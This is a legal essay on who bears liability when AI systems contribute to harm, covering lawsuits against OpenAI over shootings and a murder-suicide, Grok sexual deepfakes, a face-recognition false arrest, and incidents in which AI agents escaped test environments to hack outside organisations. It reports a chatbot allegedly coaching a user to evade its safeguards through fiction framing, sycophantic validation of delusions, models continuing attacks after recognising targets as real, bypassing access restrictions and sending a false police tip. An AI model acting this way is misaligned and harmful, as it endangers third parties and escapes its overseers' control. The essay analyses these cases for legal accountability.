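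Warnings are even easier to issue than precautions are to take. A voice-cloning company can publish tips on protecting your voice, change nothing about its product, and later cite the tips in court as evidence that the victim should have known better. Victims will look more careless as companies issue more warnings. A judge should therefore give little weight to a warning from the party that benefits from it, especially if the victim had no reason to read it.

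Seat belt laws also show a way to keep advice from becoming a duty. Many American states require people to wear seat belts and fine those who don't, but forbid defendants from using an unfastened belt to reduce an injured person's damages. Legislators could similarly stop defendants from reducing damages because someone had no family password, didn't make their accounts private or filed no removal requests. Public agencies could then strongly recommend these precautions without giving defendants an argument for paying less.

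## Who should answer when a user turns an AI system against someone?

A person who plans a murder with a chatbot's help is clearly responsible for the murder. But many users who commit crimes with a chatbot's help are dead, in prison or unable to pay, so victims and their families sue the company behind the AI system. A court then has to decide whether the company shares responsibility for a crime it did not intend.

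Most of these suits are against OpenAI, which develops and runs ChatGPT. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported that 30 new suits had been filed over a single school shooting in Canada. Many of the others concern users who harmed themselves. No court has yet decided, in any reported ruling, whether OpenAI owed a duty of care to someone a user attacked.

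### What OpenAI knew

The cases differ most in how much OpenAI could have known before the attack.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) describes a second suit, brought by a woman who was injured. OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out one of the Florida suits. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no legal duty to alert anyone, Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also invokes the constitutional right to free speech, but the widow argues that this right doesn't protect the company here, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Press reports don't yet show a ruling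 on these arguments.

James Gates of Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an alleged plot by his estranged wife to poison him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises his claim that ChatGPT reinforced her delusion that he was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing, then produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. He blames weak safeguards and says OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. No ruling has appeared yet. North Carolina still follows the old rule that bars careless claimants from recovering any damages, so if its law applies, Gates could get nothing should a jury find him even slightly careless about his own safety.

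In the Connecticut case, the danger built up over months before Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over what it calls a "defective product that validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother". Soelberg's estate is also suing, alleging that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was risky for mentally ill people and rushed or ignored its own safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o, the model he used.

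OpenAI asked Richard Seeborg, the federal judge in the son's case, to wait for the mother's case in the state courts, and he refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reason, which is important for non-users even though the ruling was only procedural. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may differ from the risk that he would hurt his mother. Evidence that chatbots can push users towards suicide may therefore do little to support a claim over the death of a relative whom a user kills.

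OpenAI knew most about the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. In June 2025, OpenAI had banned her account after flagging it for what the plaintiffs call "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Staff discussed alerting the police but decided against it, and she opened a second account.

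Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing. Between them, they allege that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter, that ChatGPT was defective and that the company aided and abetted the attack. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites claims by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

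Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) explains that OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. The witnesses are there, but Canadian courts have also capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978. In a motion that became public on 7 December, the company also denied having any duty to tell the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's claim that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures mean little without the number of requests ChatGPT answered. The refusals may even hurt OpenAI's case, because they show that its software repeatedly detected something wrong.

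In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations sealed, apart from narrow redactions such as instructions for making weapons. She has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to act.

In a fifth case, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write fake clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues, and that the chatbot encouraged him to send her death threats. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI's software shut his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons". The next day, an employee allegedly reviewed his conversations, which named people he was targeting, and restored the account. She says the company did nothing when she reported the abuse. OpenAI says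 it suspended the account in April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A judge then ordered it to keep the account locked until a further hearing.

### Why an enabler can escape liability

If a customer threatens to shoot his brother, a barber who overhears usually has no legal duty to warn the brother. American courts start from the rule that people have no duty to control others or to protect strangers from them. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's Supreme Court explained that a duty requires either a special relationship or conduct by the defendant that made the danger worse.

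The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make two kinds of claim against OpenAI. The first, that it failed to call the police, has attracted more attention, but it requires a special relationship because staying silent normally isn't a legal wrong. The second, that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, is legally stronger because a company is responsible for risks it creates even without such a relationship.

A deliberate crime can also break the chain of causation, leaving the criminal as the only legal cause of the harm. Courts now generally make an exception when the defendant's conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime. If a hotel gives a stranger the key to a guest's room and the stranger attacks the guest, the hotel can't put all the blame on the stranger, because room keys are meant to keep strangers out. If OpenAI should have had safeguards against helping killers, a killing is the kind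 of crime those safeguards would be meant to prevent.

OpenAI argues in Florida that it could not have known the plan, which is an argument about foreseeability. A similar argument succeeded in *James v. Meow Media* (2002). A 14-year-old boy in Kentucky had shot three classmates dead, and their parents sued the makers of video games and a film that he had enjoyed. The court thought his reaction too peculiar to foresee. But unlike a film company, which never learns who is watching, a chatbot company holds its users' conversations. If the Florida gunman asked only questions that any student might ask, OpenAI should win on this point. If the conversation as a whole showed a plan, the fact that no employee read it is a weak defense, since the company chose to have software answer him.

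Free speech does not always protect a speaker whose words lead someone to harm a third party. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who could find a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The court held the station liable, although it had only broadcast. A court could treat a chatbot's encouragement in the same way. In 2025, a judge held that Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, had not shown at that early stage that free speech barred a claim over a teenage user's suicide, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

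Aiding and abetting is much harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use the same services as everyone else, because the companies had not knowingly participated in the attack. A publisher came close to liability in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), after a contract killer followed its murder manual and killed three people. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of that argument, that it meant the book to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it plainly did not want the shooter to succeed, since it had banned her account.

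### Therapists and the people their patients threaten

OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty, a reference to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

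California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, if the therapist recognises the danger or should recognise it by professional standards. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the court set a limit. A teenager in custody had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood. The county released him without warning anyone, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

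A chatbot is a poor match for a therapist in some ways. Therapists are trained to judge danger, meet their patients and treat a few dozen at a time. A chatbot company has vast numbers of users, and it may be unable to tell who is writing a novel and who is planning a murder. But Soelberg talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours over several months, which is more time than most patients spend with a psychologist. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that his estate accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. It would be odd if a company whose product took on a counsellor's role for that long had none of a counsellor's duties.

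The requirement of an identifiable victim divides the cases differently. Adams, Gates and Doe were all identifiable, whereas public accounts of the flagged Tumbler Ridge conversations mention gun violence but no named target. *Thompson* therefore helps OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case, though perhaps not decisively. The *Thompson* court doubted that warning a whole neighbourhood would achieve much, but a company can report a dangerous person to the police without knowing whom he will attack.

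*Tarasoff* fits Doe's allegations best, because an employee had allegedly seen the names and she had complained. It fits the Florida case worst, because OpenAI denies knowing of the plan and a Florida appeal court refused in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991) to impose the *Tarasoff* duty even on a psychiatrist.

### Handing over the keys

Negligent entrustment makes people liable if they supply something to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend and paralysed her. Florida's Supreme Court held that she could recover damages from the shop even though he had fired deliberately.

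This rule has an advantage over *Tarasoff* because the supplier needs to know only that this user is dangerous, not whom the user will attack. In one respect, it also fits a chatbot better than a rifle. A shop loses control of the rifle when the customer leaves, but OpenAI supplies ChatGPT again with every answer and can stop at any time.

It is difficult to show what the company knew about the particular user. OpenAI stopped entrusting Van Rootselaar with anything when it banned her in June 2025, so the claim depends on her second account and whether the company should have recognised her. Failing to recognise her would look careless if she used the same phone or payment card, but not if she took real trouble to hide. Doe's claim is stronger because she alleges that OpenAI took the tool away and then gave it back.

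A court might also limit entrustment claims to physical things such as cars and guns, as courts have often done with product claims, though the distinction matters little to a person the user hurts.

### Designs that make harm likely

A claim about design doesn't depend on the company knowing anything about the particular user. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver was allegedly going over 100 mph while using a Snapchat feature that displayed her speed on a photo. She hit another car and badly injured Wentworth Maynard, who was not using the app. Snapchat argued that it owed him nothing because she had misused the product. Georgia's Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a manufacturer must use reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks from its designs, including some risks from misuse.

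The Adams case is the closest match. The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o's sycophancy (its tendency to agree with users) and a memory feature that carried Soelberg's delusions from one conversation to the next. If they are right, the danger came from features that OpenAI chose and could have changed for everybody. The company could reply that most users like an agreeable chatbot with a good memory, and that few become violent. The plaintiffs would need to show that a safer version was feasible and would probably have made a difference to a man who was already ill.

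The design argument is weaker when a user asks for ordinary information, such as how a common medicine becomes poisonous, which a library could also provide. But Gates alleges a plan tailored to killing a particular man, and a chatbot could refuse to write such a plan without depriving honest users of anything.

### Fake nudes on request

Sexual deepfakes are an easier case for liability than any of the shootings. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

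Most of OpenAI's defences would not work for xAI. Users often made the requests in public replies, so xAI could have seen them without reading anyone's private conversations. Grok produced the harmful images itself and posted them on X, so xAI would struggle to argue that a later crime broke the chain of causation. The people depicted were identifiable from their photographs. A user who asks for an image of a stranger in a transparent bikini also makes the purpose clear, rather than hiding it behind innocent questions.

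The company could also have blocked much of it. In mid-January 2026 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Reporters found gaps in the restriction, but it shows that a restriction was possible within weeks. The maker of a general image tool may not be able to stop every determined user, but it can at least refuse requests in which the user openly states the purpose.

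Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI that month, arguing that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI sued her in turn, saying its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. If courts accept that argument, people can lose their choice of court because they once opened a social media account, even if they never asked Grok for anything. Other women have brought a proposed class action, a single claim on behalf of many people. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas.

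In American law, Section 230 mostly protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection fits much less well when a company's own system makes the picture. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected it as a defence for chatbots. Private lawsuits under other laws matter here because the Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue the platform.

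### What a wider duty would cost

A company with a duty to report dangerous users would have to look for them by monitoring private conversations, including those in which people discuss abuse, illness or thoughts that frighten them. The duty is therefore less modest than it sounds after a school shooting.

Violent users are also so rare that even accurate screening would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 will attack somebody this year. Screening software that identifies 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000 would still flag 50,000 innocent people, or 1,250 for every attacker it identifies. (These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would show the same problem.) Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms, but if they face liability for missing an attacker and none for a false report, they will send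 doubtful cases to the police. An armed police visit would harm a teenager who was only writing a horror story, and who may be mentally ill.

The history of *Tarasoff* is another reason for caution. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, so the figure could be wrong, but it is at least evidence against assuming that a duty to warn saves lives.

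Refusing more requests can also turn away people with good reasons to ask about poisons, such as crime writers, nurses and frightened partners. OpenAI also says that after a run of cautious answers, Van Rootselaar complained about the newer version and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by over 90%. If she did move to another service, one company's strict safeguards may not have protected anyone.

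It is also uncertain what the police would have done. The shooting came about eight months after the ban. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did tell the police, who let Poddar go.

These objections are strong against a general duty to search for dangerous users, but much weaker against a duty to act on what the company already knows. When an employee has read a conversation and believes that the user is planning to shoot people, reporting it requires no extra surveillance. When a woman reports that a user is threatening to kill her, the company only has to read her message. Any argument by OpenAI that privacy law prevented it from acting may be weaker since Judge Corley found that it had not shown that the main federal law on stored messages applies to ChatGPT, although she was deciding only whether to seal the conversations.

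### Dividing fault between a killer and a company

Suppose a jury finds that OpenAI was careless and must assign it a percentage of the fault. Comparing two careless drivers is difficult, but comparing a murder with a missed report is close to meaningless, because one person wanted the victim dead and the other failed to pay attention. Jurors who focus on how wicked each party was will put nearly all the fault on the killer. In the Hawaii case of the security guard who let a killer into the building, the killer received 92% and the owners 3%. Jurors who focus on who could most easily have prevented the death might well give the company half.

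Dividing the loss by relative blame has a perverse result under several liability, where each defendant pays only its own share. The worse the crime, the smaller the share of the careless company that should have guarded against it. A company that fails to stop a massacre could pay a smaller fraction of the loss than one that fails to stop a scuffle.

American states handle this problem differently. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% of the fault on a man who had attacked a customer at a bar, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. California makes careless defendants jointly liable for financial losses but liable only for their own share of other losses, such as pain or the loss of a parent's companionship. The bar therefore paid only 20% of the non-financial damages.

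Nebraska, like Florida in the Walmart shooting case, instead held the negligent party responsible for the criminals' share of the damages. Brandon Teena, a young transgender man, told a sheriff in December 1993 that two men had raped him. The sheriff did not arrest them, and about a week after the rape they murdered him. His mother sued the county. The trial judge cut the damages by 85% for the killers' share and a further 1% for Brandon's own supposed negligence. In *Brandon v. County of Richardson* (2001), the state's Supreme Court rejected both deductions. The sheriff's duty was to protect Brandon from those two men, so the county could not use their crime to reduce what it owed.

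The *Restatement* on apportionment, an influential summary of American law from 2000, proposes a third approach. The jury assigns everyone, including the criminal, a percentage of responsibility, but a defendant that carelessly failed to protect the victim from a specific crime is also liable for the criminal's share. It then has a right to recover that share from the criminal.

Suppose a killing causes a family $2 million in financial losses and $8 million in other losses. A jury would put 95% of the fault on the killer, who has no money, and 5% on an AI company.

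| Rule | The family collects from the company |
|---|---|
| Several liability for everything | $500,000 |
| California's split rule | $2.4 million |
| Killer left out of the comparison, as in Nebraska | $10 million |
| Company also answers for the killer's share, as in the *Restatement* | $10 million |

The gap is so large that the choice of rule may matter more than the jury's view of the company. A defendant's 5% share of the fault measures how bad its conduct was compared with a murder, and almost any carelessness looks small in that comparison. If its duty was to guard against this kind of attack, the killer's wickedness is no reason to pay the family less, though the defendant will understandably resent paying $10 million. Even full liability helps the family only if the company has the money. Character.AI, which faced claims over several teenage suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October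 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

The argument for leaving out the killer does not apply to other careless parties. A jury can reasonably compare a company that failed to report a user with a police force that ignored a report or a parent who left a gun unlocked. OpenAI has told the court that the Tumbler Ridge shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, is responsible for some of those services, so its claim could shrink if a jury finds that it was careless too.

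## Who should answer when nobody intended the harm?

In the shooting and deepfake cases, somebody meant to hurt the victim. But when a deployer trusts a wrong output, or an AI agent does something nobody told it to do, everyone involved can say, often truthfully, that they never wanted any harm.

### A false match in Detroit

In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams outside his home near Detroit, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They suspected him of stealing about $3,800 worth of watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurry image from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photo as a possible match. A Detroit detective then put the photo in a line-up for a security contractor, who picked Williams out even though she had seen the thief only on the video. Williams spent about 30 hours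 in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

He sued the city, which settled in June 2024 for $300,000. Detroit also agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly followed one.

Williams sued the deployer and not the software's supplier. His case against the supplier would have been weak. The state police had warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. The software's mistake led to an arrest only because officers skipped the ordinary checks.

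He also had an advantage over most victims of a bad output, because the US Constitution forbids the police to arrest people without good grounds. Shops owe their customers no such duty. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, but the customers got no money from the order.

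### Agents that broke in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test. A follow-up investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

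Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models did, but he is not suing OpenAI (TechSpot, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). A public interest law group has sued, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, but OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

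Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a check of 141,006 of the company's test runs and how its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. In the most serious case, a model obtained login credentials and reached several hundred rows of a real company's data.

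The first search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some milder episodes. For example, Claude had got round access restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it notified each agency.

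One of the sites collects tips for the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and perform example tasks on random webpages, submitted a form there suggesting that it might know something about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached them. They still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

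| Who was affected | How long discovery took | What the company accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It announced the break-in itself; OpenAI identified the agents five days later | OpenAI accepts that the agents were its own, but rejects the lawsuit |
| Three organisations | Three to four months for the earliest incidents | Anthropic is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
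| A fourth organisation | At least six months | Anthropic accepts that its first search missed the incident |
| Philadelphia police | 81 days until Anthropic told them | Anthropic accepts that the model should not have sent the form, and is changing its training |

Anthropic's phrase "as if" is careful. It promises to fix the problems, which is different from accepting legal liability for them.

The two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. They might never have found out if the company had not looked and then told them. A company that has to pay for whatever it finds has a reason not to look, so any rule that makes developers pay more also needs to require them to keep records and report incidents.

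### Negligence, employees, products and reservoirs

Negligence is the obvious claim against Anthropic. Its July account lists precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since built software that blocks such attempts and alerts a human. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. American courts generally don't let claimants use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, since that would discourage improvements, but the July list concerns what Anthropic failed to do at the time.

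Damage would be harder to prove. An organisation that noticed nothing may have lost little beyond the cost of finding out what happened, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

Anthropic thinks the July incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. That helps a claimant, because a jury can easily understand a wrongly configured machine. The claimant's case is much harder if everybody sets an agent up properly and it still does something harmful, because the claimant then has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Nobody yet knows how to train an agent that never misbehaves, so there may be no such precaution.

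Vicarious liability, the rule that holds employers liable for their employees' wrongs, would avoid this problem. The claim that OpenAI is responsible for its agents sounds like this rule because the word "agent" is ambiguous. In law, according to the definition Kolt quotes, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and software can't agree to anything. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) calls the discussion of vicarious liability for AI agents "misplaced", since the law treats them as tools.

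The cases on employees fit the Claude break-ins surprisingly well. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across a rival to block it and overturned the other bus. His employer had expressly forbidden this but still had to pay, because he was doing his job, however badly. The Claude models that broke into real companies were likewise carrying out the hacking exercise they had been given.

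Another old case suggests how to choose between a developer and a user. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority hired out a crane together with its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirers told the driver what to move, but the authority remained liable because the hirers had no say in how he worked the crane. Like the hirers, a restaurant owner who asks an agent to fix his website chooses the task, while the developer's training largely determines how the agent does it.

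Kolt sees a limit to the comparison with employees, because employers control staff through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. These methods may not work on AI agents that act at enormous speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. This lack of control weakens the case for extending vicarious liability to AI if the doctrine rests on the employer's control, but strengthens it if the doctrine rests on making businesses pay for the risks they create for profit. The second rationale seems better, since vicarious liability already makes employers pay for harm they could not have prevented.

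Product liability suits the face-recognition software better than the break-ins. A strict product claim generally requires a seller, and OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their agents, not selling them. Williams would instead have had to prove a defect in software that produces some false matches even when it works well. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bolt, so that the claimant would not have to show that a safer design existed. This could matter for face recognition, since American government tests in 2019 found that many systems produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. But the claimant would still have to obtain the training data, and a court would have to decide how much data is adequate.

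The strictest traditional rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. They usually ask whether the activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes care, and whether it is uncommon. Letting hundreds of agents practise hacking is certainly uncommon. But the American rule mainly covers physical harm, so it applies poorly to stolen data and not at all to an ordinary office chatbot.

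### People who chose to rely on an agent

Herbosch thinks tort law should be adjusted for AI rather than replaced, and first asks whether the victim chose to rely on the system. A client who uses an AI tool instead of a lawyer has made that choice. A patient may not know that their doctor is using AI to read a scan, and a cyclist does not know that the car that hits them is partly self-driving.

People who choose to rely on a tool can decide how far to trust it. If they bear some of the loss, they have a reason to check its work. If they also know how reliable it is, they will buy better tools, and developers will have to compete on quality. But developers often can't predict a complex system's behaviour well enough to tell anyone how reliable it is. Herbosch favours strict liability for those systems, reduced when the person relying on the system was careless.

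This reasoning doesn't apply to outsiders. Making the cyclist bear the loss would not make them more careful, because people can't guard against a system they don't know about. Responsibility should therefore move to the developer and the deployer, who can change their behaviour.

Williams is clearly an outsider. Hugging Face is one too, although any company with servers knows that somebody may attack them. Anthropic says its models exploited basic weaknesses in the organisations' security, which could support an argument that the victims were partly at fault, though its July account doesn't make that argument. Still, a court could reasonably reduce the damages awarded to a firm that had ignored a specific warning, as the one with the unpatched servers had.

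One serious complication for strict liability towards outsiders, according to Herbosch, is that they also benefit from good systems without paying for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driving system reduces the cost of crashes to outsiders from $30 million a year to $10 million, saving them $20 million. If the maker has to pay for the remaining $10 million of harm but can earn only $6 million from the system, it will withdraw the system, and the cost to outsiders will go back up to $30 million. The law could excuse makers whose systems do at least as well as a careful person, but those makers would then have less reason to improve their systems further. Herbosch wants the law to reward progress beyond the human level too.

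Kolt's more practical criterion assigns responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm and who can repair it. By both measures, the city is responsible in the Detroit case, because its officers could have investigated properly and it had the money to compensate Williams. In the break-ins, the AI companies are responsible by both measures. Repair there also requires full records of what the agents did, which only the company that ran the tests has, so Delangue's request for them is sensible.

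The party that could have prevented a harm may not be the one that can pay for it. The restaurant owner could have prevented the loss of the shop's order data by telling the agent that he shared the server, but he can't afford to compensate the shop. The AI company can, whether or not it could have done much to prevent the loss. If ability to pay were enough, every rich company connected to an accident would be liable. Disney was once held liable for most of the damages from an accident in which it was 1% at fault. It makes more sense to ask first who had a real chance to prevent the harm, and to use ability to pay only to decide which of those parties the victim can collect from.

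### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to make AI developers strictly liable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, because nobody can reliably predict or control what the systems will do. Negligence is too narrow for such systems because it depends on whether the developer failed to take a known precaution, when the more important decision may have been to release a system that nobody knew how to make safe.

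Weil's more unusual proposal addresses disasters so large that no company could pay for them. The threat of a lawsuit won't deter a company from risking such a disaster, because the company can't lose more than it has. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, even if the company had not acted maliciously.

Suppose that for every 1,000 break-ins costing $1 million each, one catastrophe costing $500 billion is likely. The developer could pay at most $100 billion, so $400 billion of the expected harm would go unpaid. Spreading this over the 1,000 smaller cases adds $400 million to each. A company that caused a $1 million break-in would owe $401 million, which would give it a strong reason to prevent the next one.

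The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to guess the numbers. If a catastrophe followed one break-in in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the addition would be only $4 million. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 400 times as large. The proposal would probably need legislation, and even then some judges might find it unconstitutional. The argument for strict liability doesn't depend on the proposal.

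### The Rhode Island bills

In 2025, Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson introduced matching bills that would impose a version of strict liability, without the enormous damages, when an AI system does something harmful "that the user never intended", in Gu's words. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025) explains that victims in these cases are unlikely to have a claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent. Weil supported the bill as balanced and friendly to innovation.

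In February 2026, Carson introduced a new version of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025). The new version (2026) has the same title, but some of its changes make a large difference.

| | 2025 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Non-users only | Anyone injured |
| Which systems | Mainly those built on models that cost over $100 million to train | Any AI system |
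| When the user's part rules out the claim | The user intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | The user intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
| What the developer's defences defeat | Strict liability only | Every kind of liability |

The 2026 text does not include the "non-user" limit that appears in accounts of the 2025 bill, so a user whose own AI agent emptied his bank account could sue the developer if he had not been negligent himself.

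However careful it was, the developer must pay if its system causes an injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" did it. The claimant doesn't have to show what went wrong in training. This is close to vicarious liability, because it depends on whether the system's behaviour was wrongful, not whether the company's was. It also avoids the objection that software can't commit a wrong. Both versions exclude defamation, so an innocent man named in an AI agent's false murder tip might not be able to use the new claim.

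**The presumption about mental state.** Many wrongs, including most computer crimes, require intent or knowledge. Under both bills, the law presumes that an AI system had the necessary state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, but can't defend itself by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

Anthropic's break-ins show how the clause might work. In four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack. A person who did that would normally have intended to break into a real company. In another incident, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A person told she was in a simulation would not have intended a real break-in before then, so the presumption might not apply. Negligence is enough under the bill, so the claimant could still argue that a reasonable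 person would have checked sooner.

Under a human standard of care, a developer escapes liability by proving that its system was as careful as the law requires people doing the same job to be. If a self-driving car hits a child whom no careful driver could have avoided, the developer doesn't pay. This partly answers Herbosch's worry that liability could discourage useful systems.

A developer is also not liable for a capability failure, in which the system fails to do what the user hoped but a person who failed in the same way would not have acted wrongfully. For example, a hospital might buy a tool that is supposed to spot tumours too small for any radiologist to see. If the tool misses one, the developer is not liable, because a radiologist who missed the same tumour would not have been negligent.

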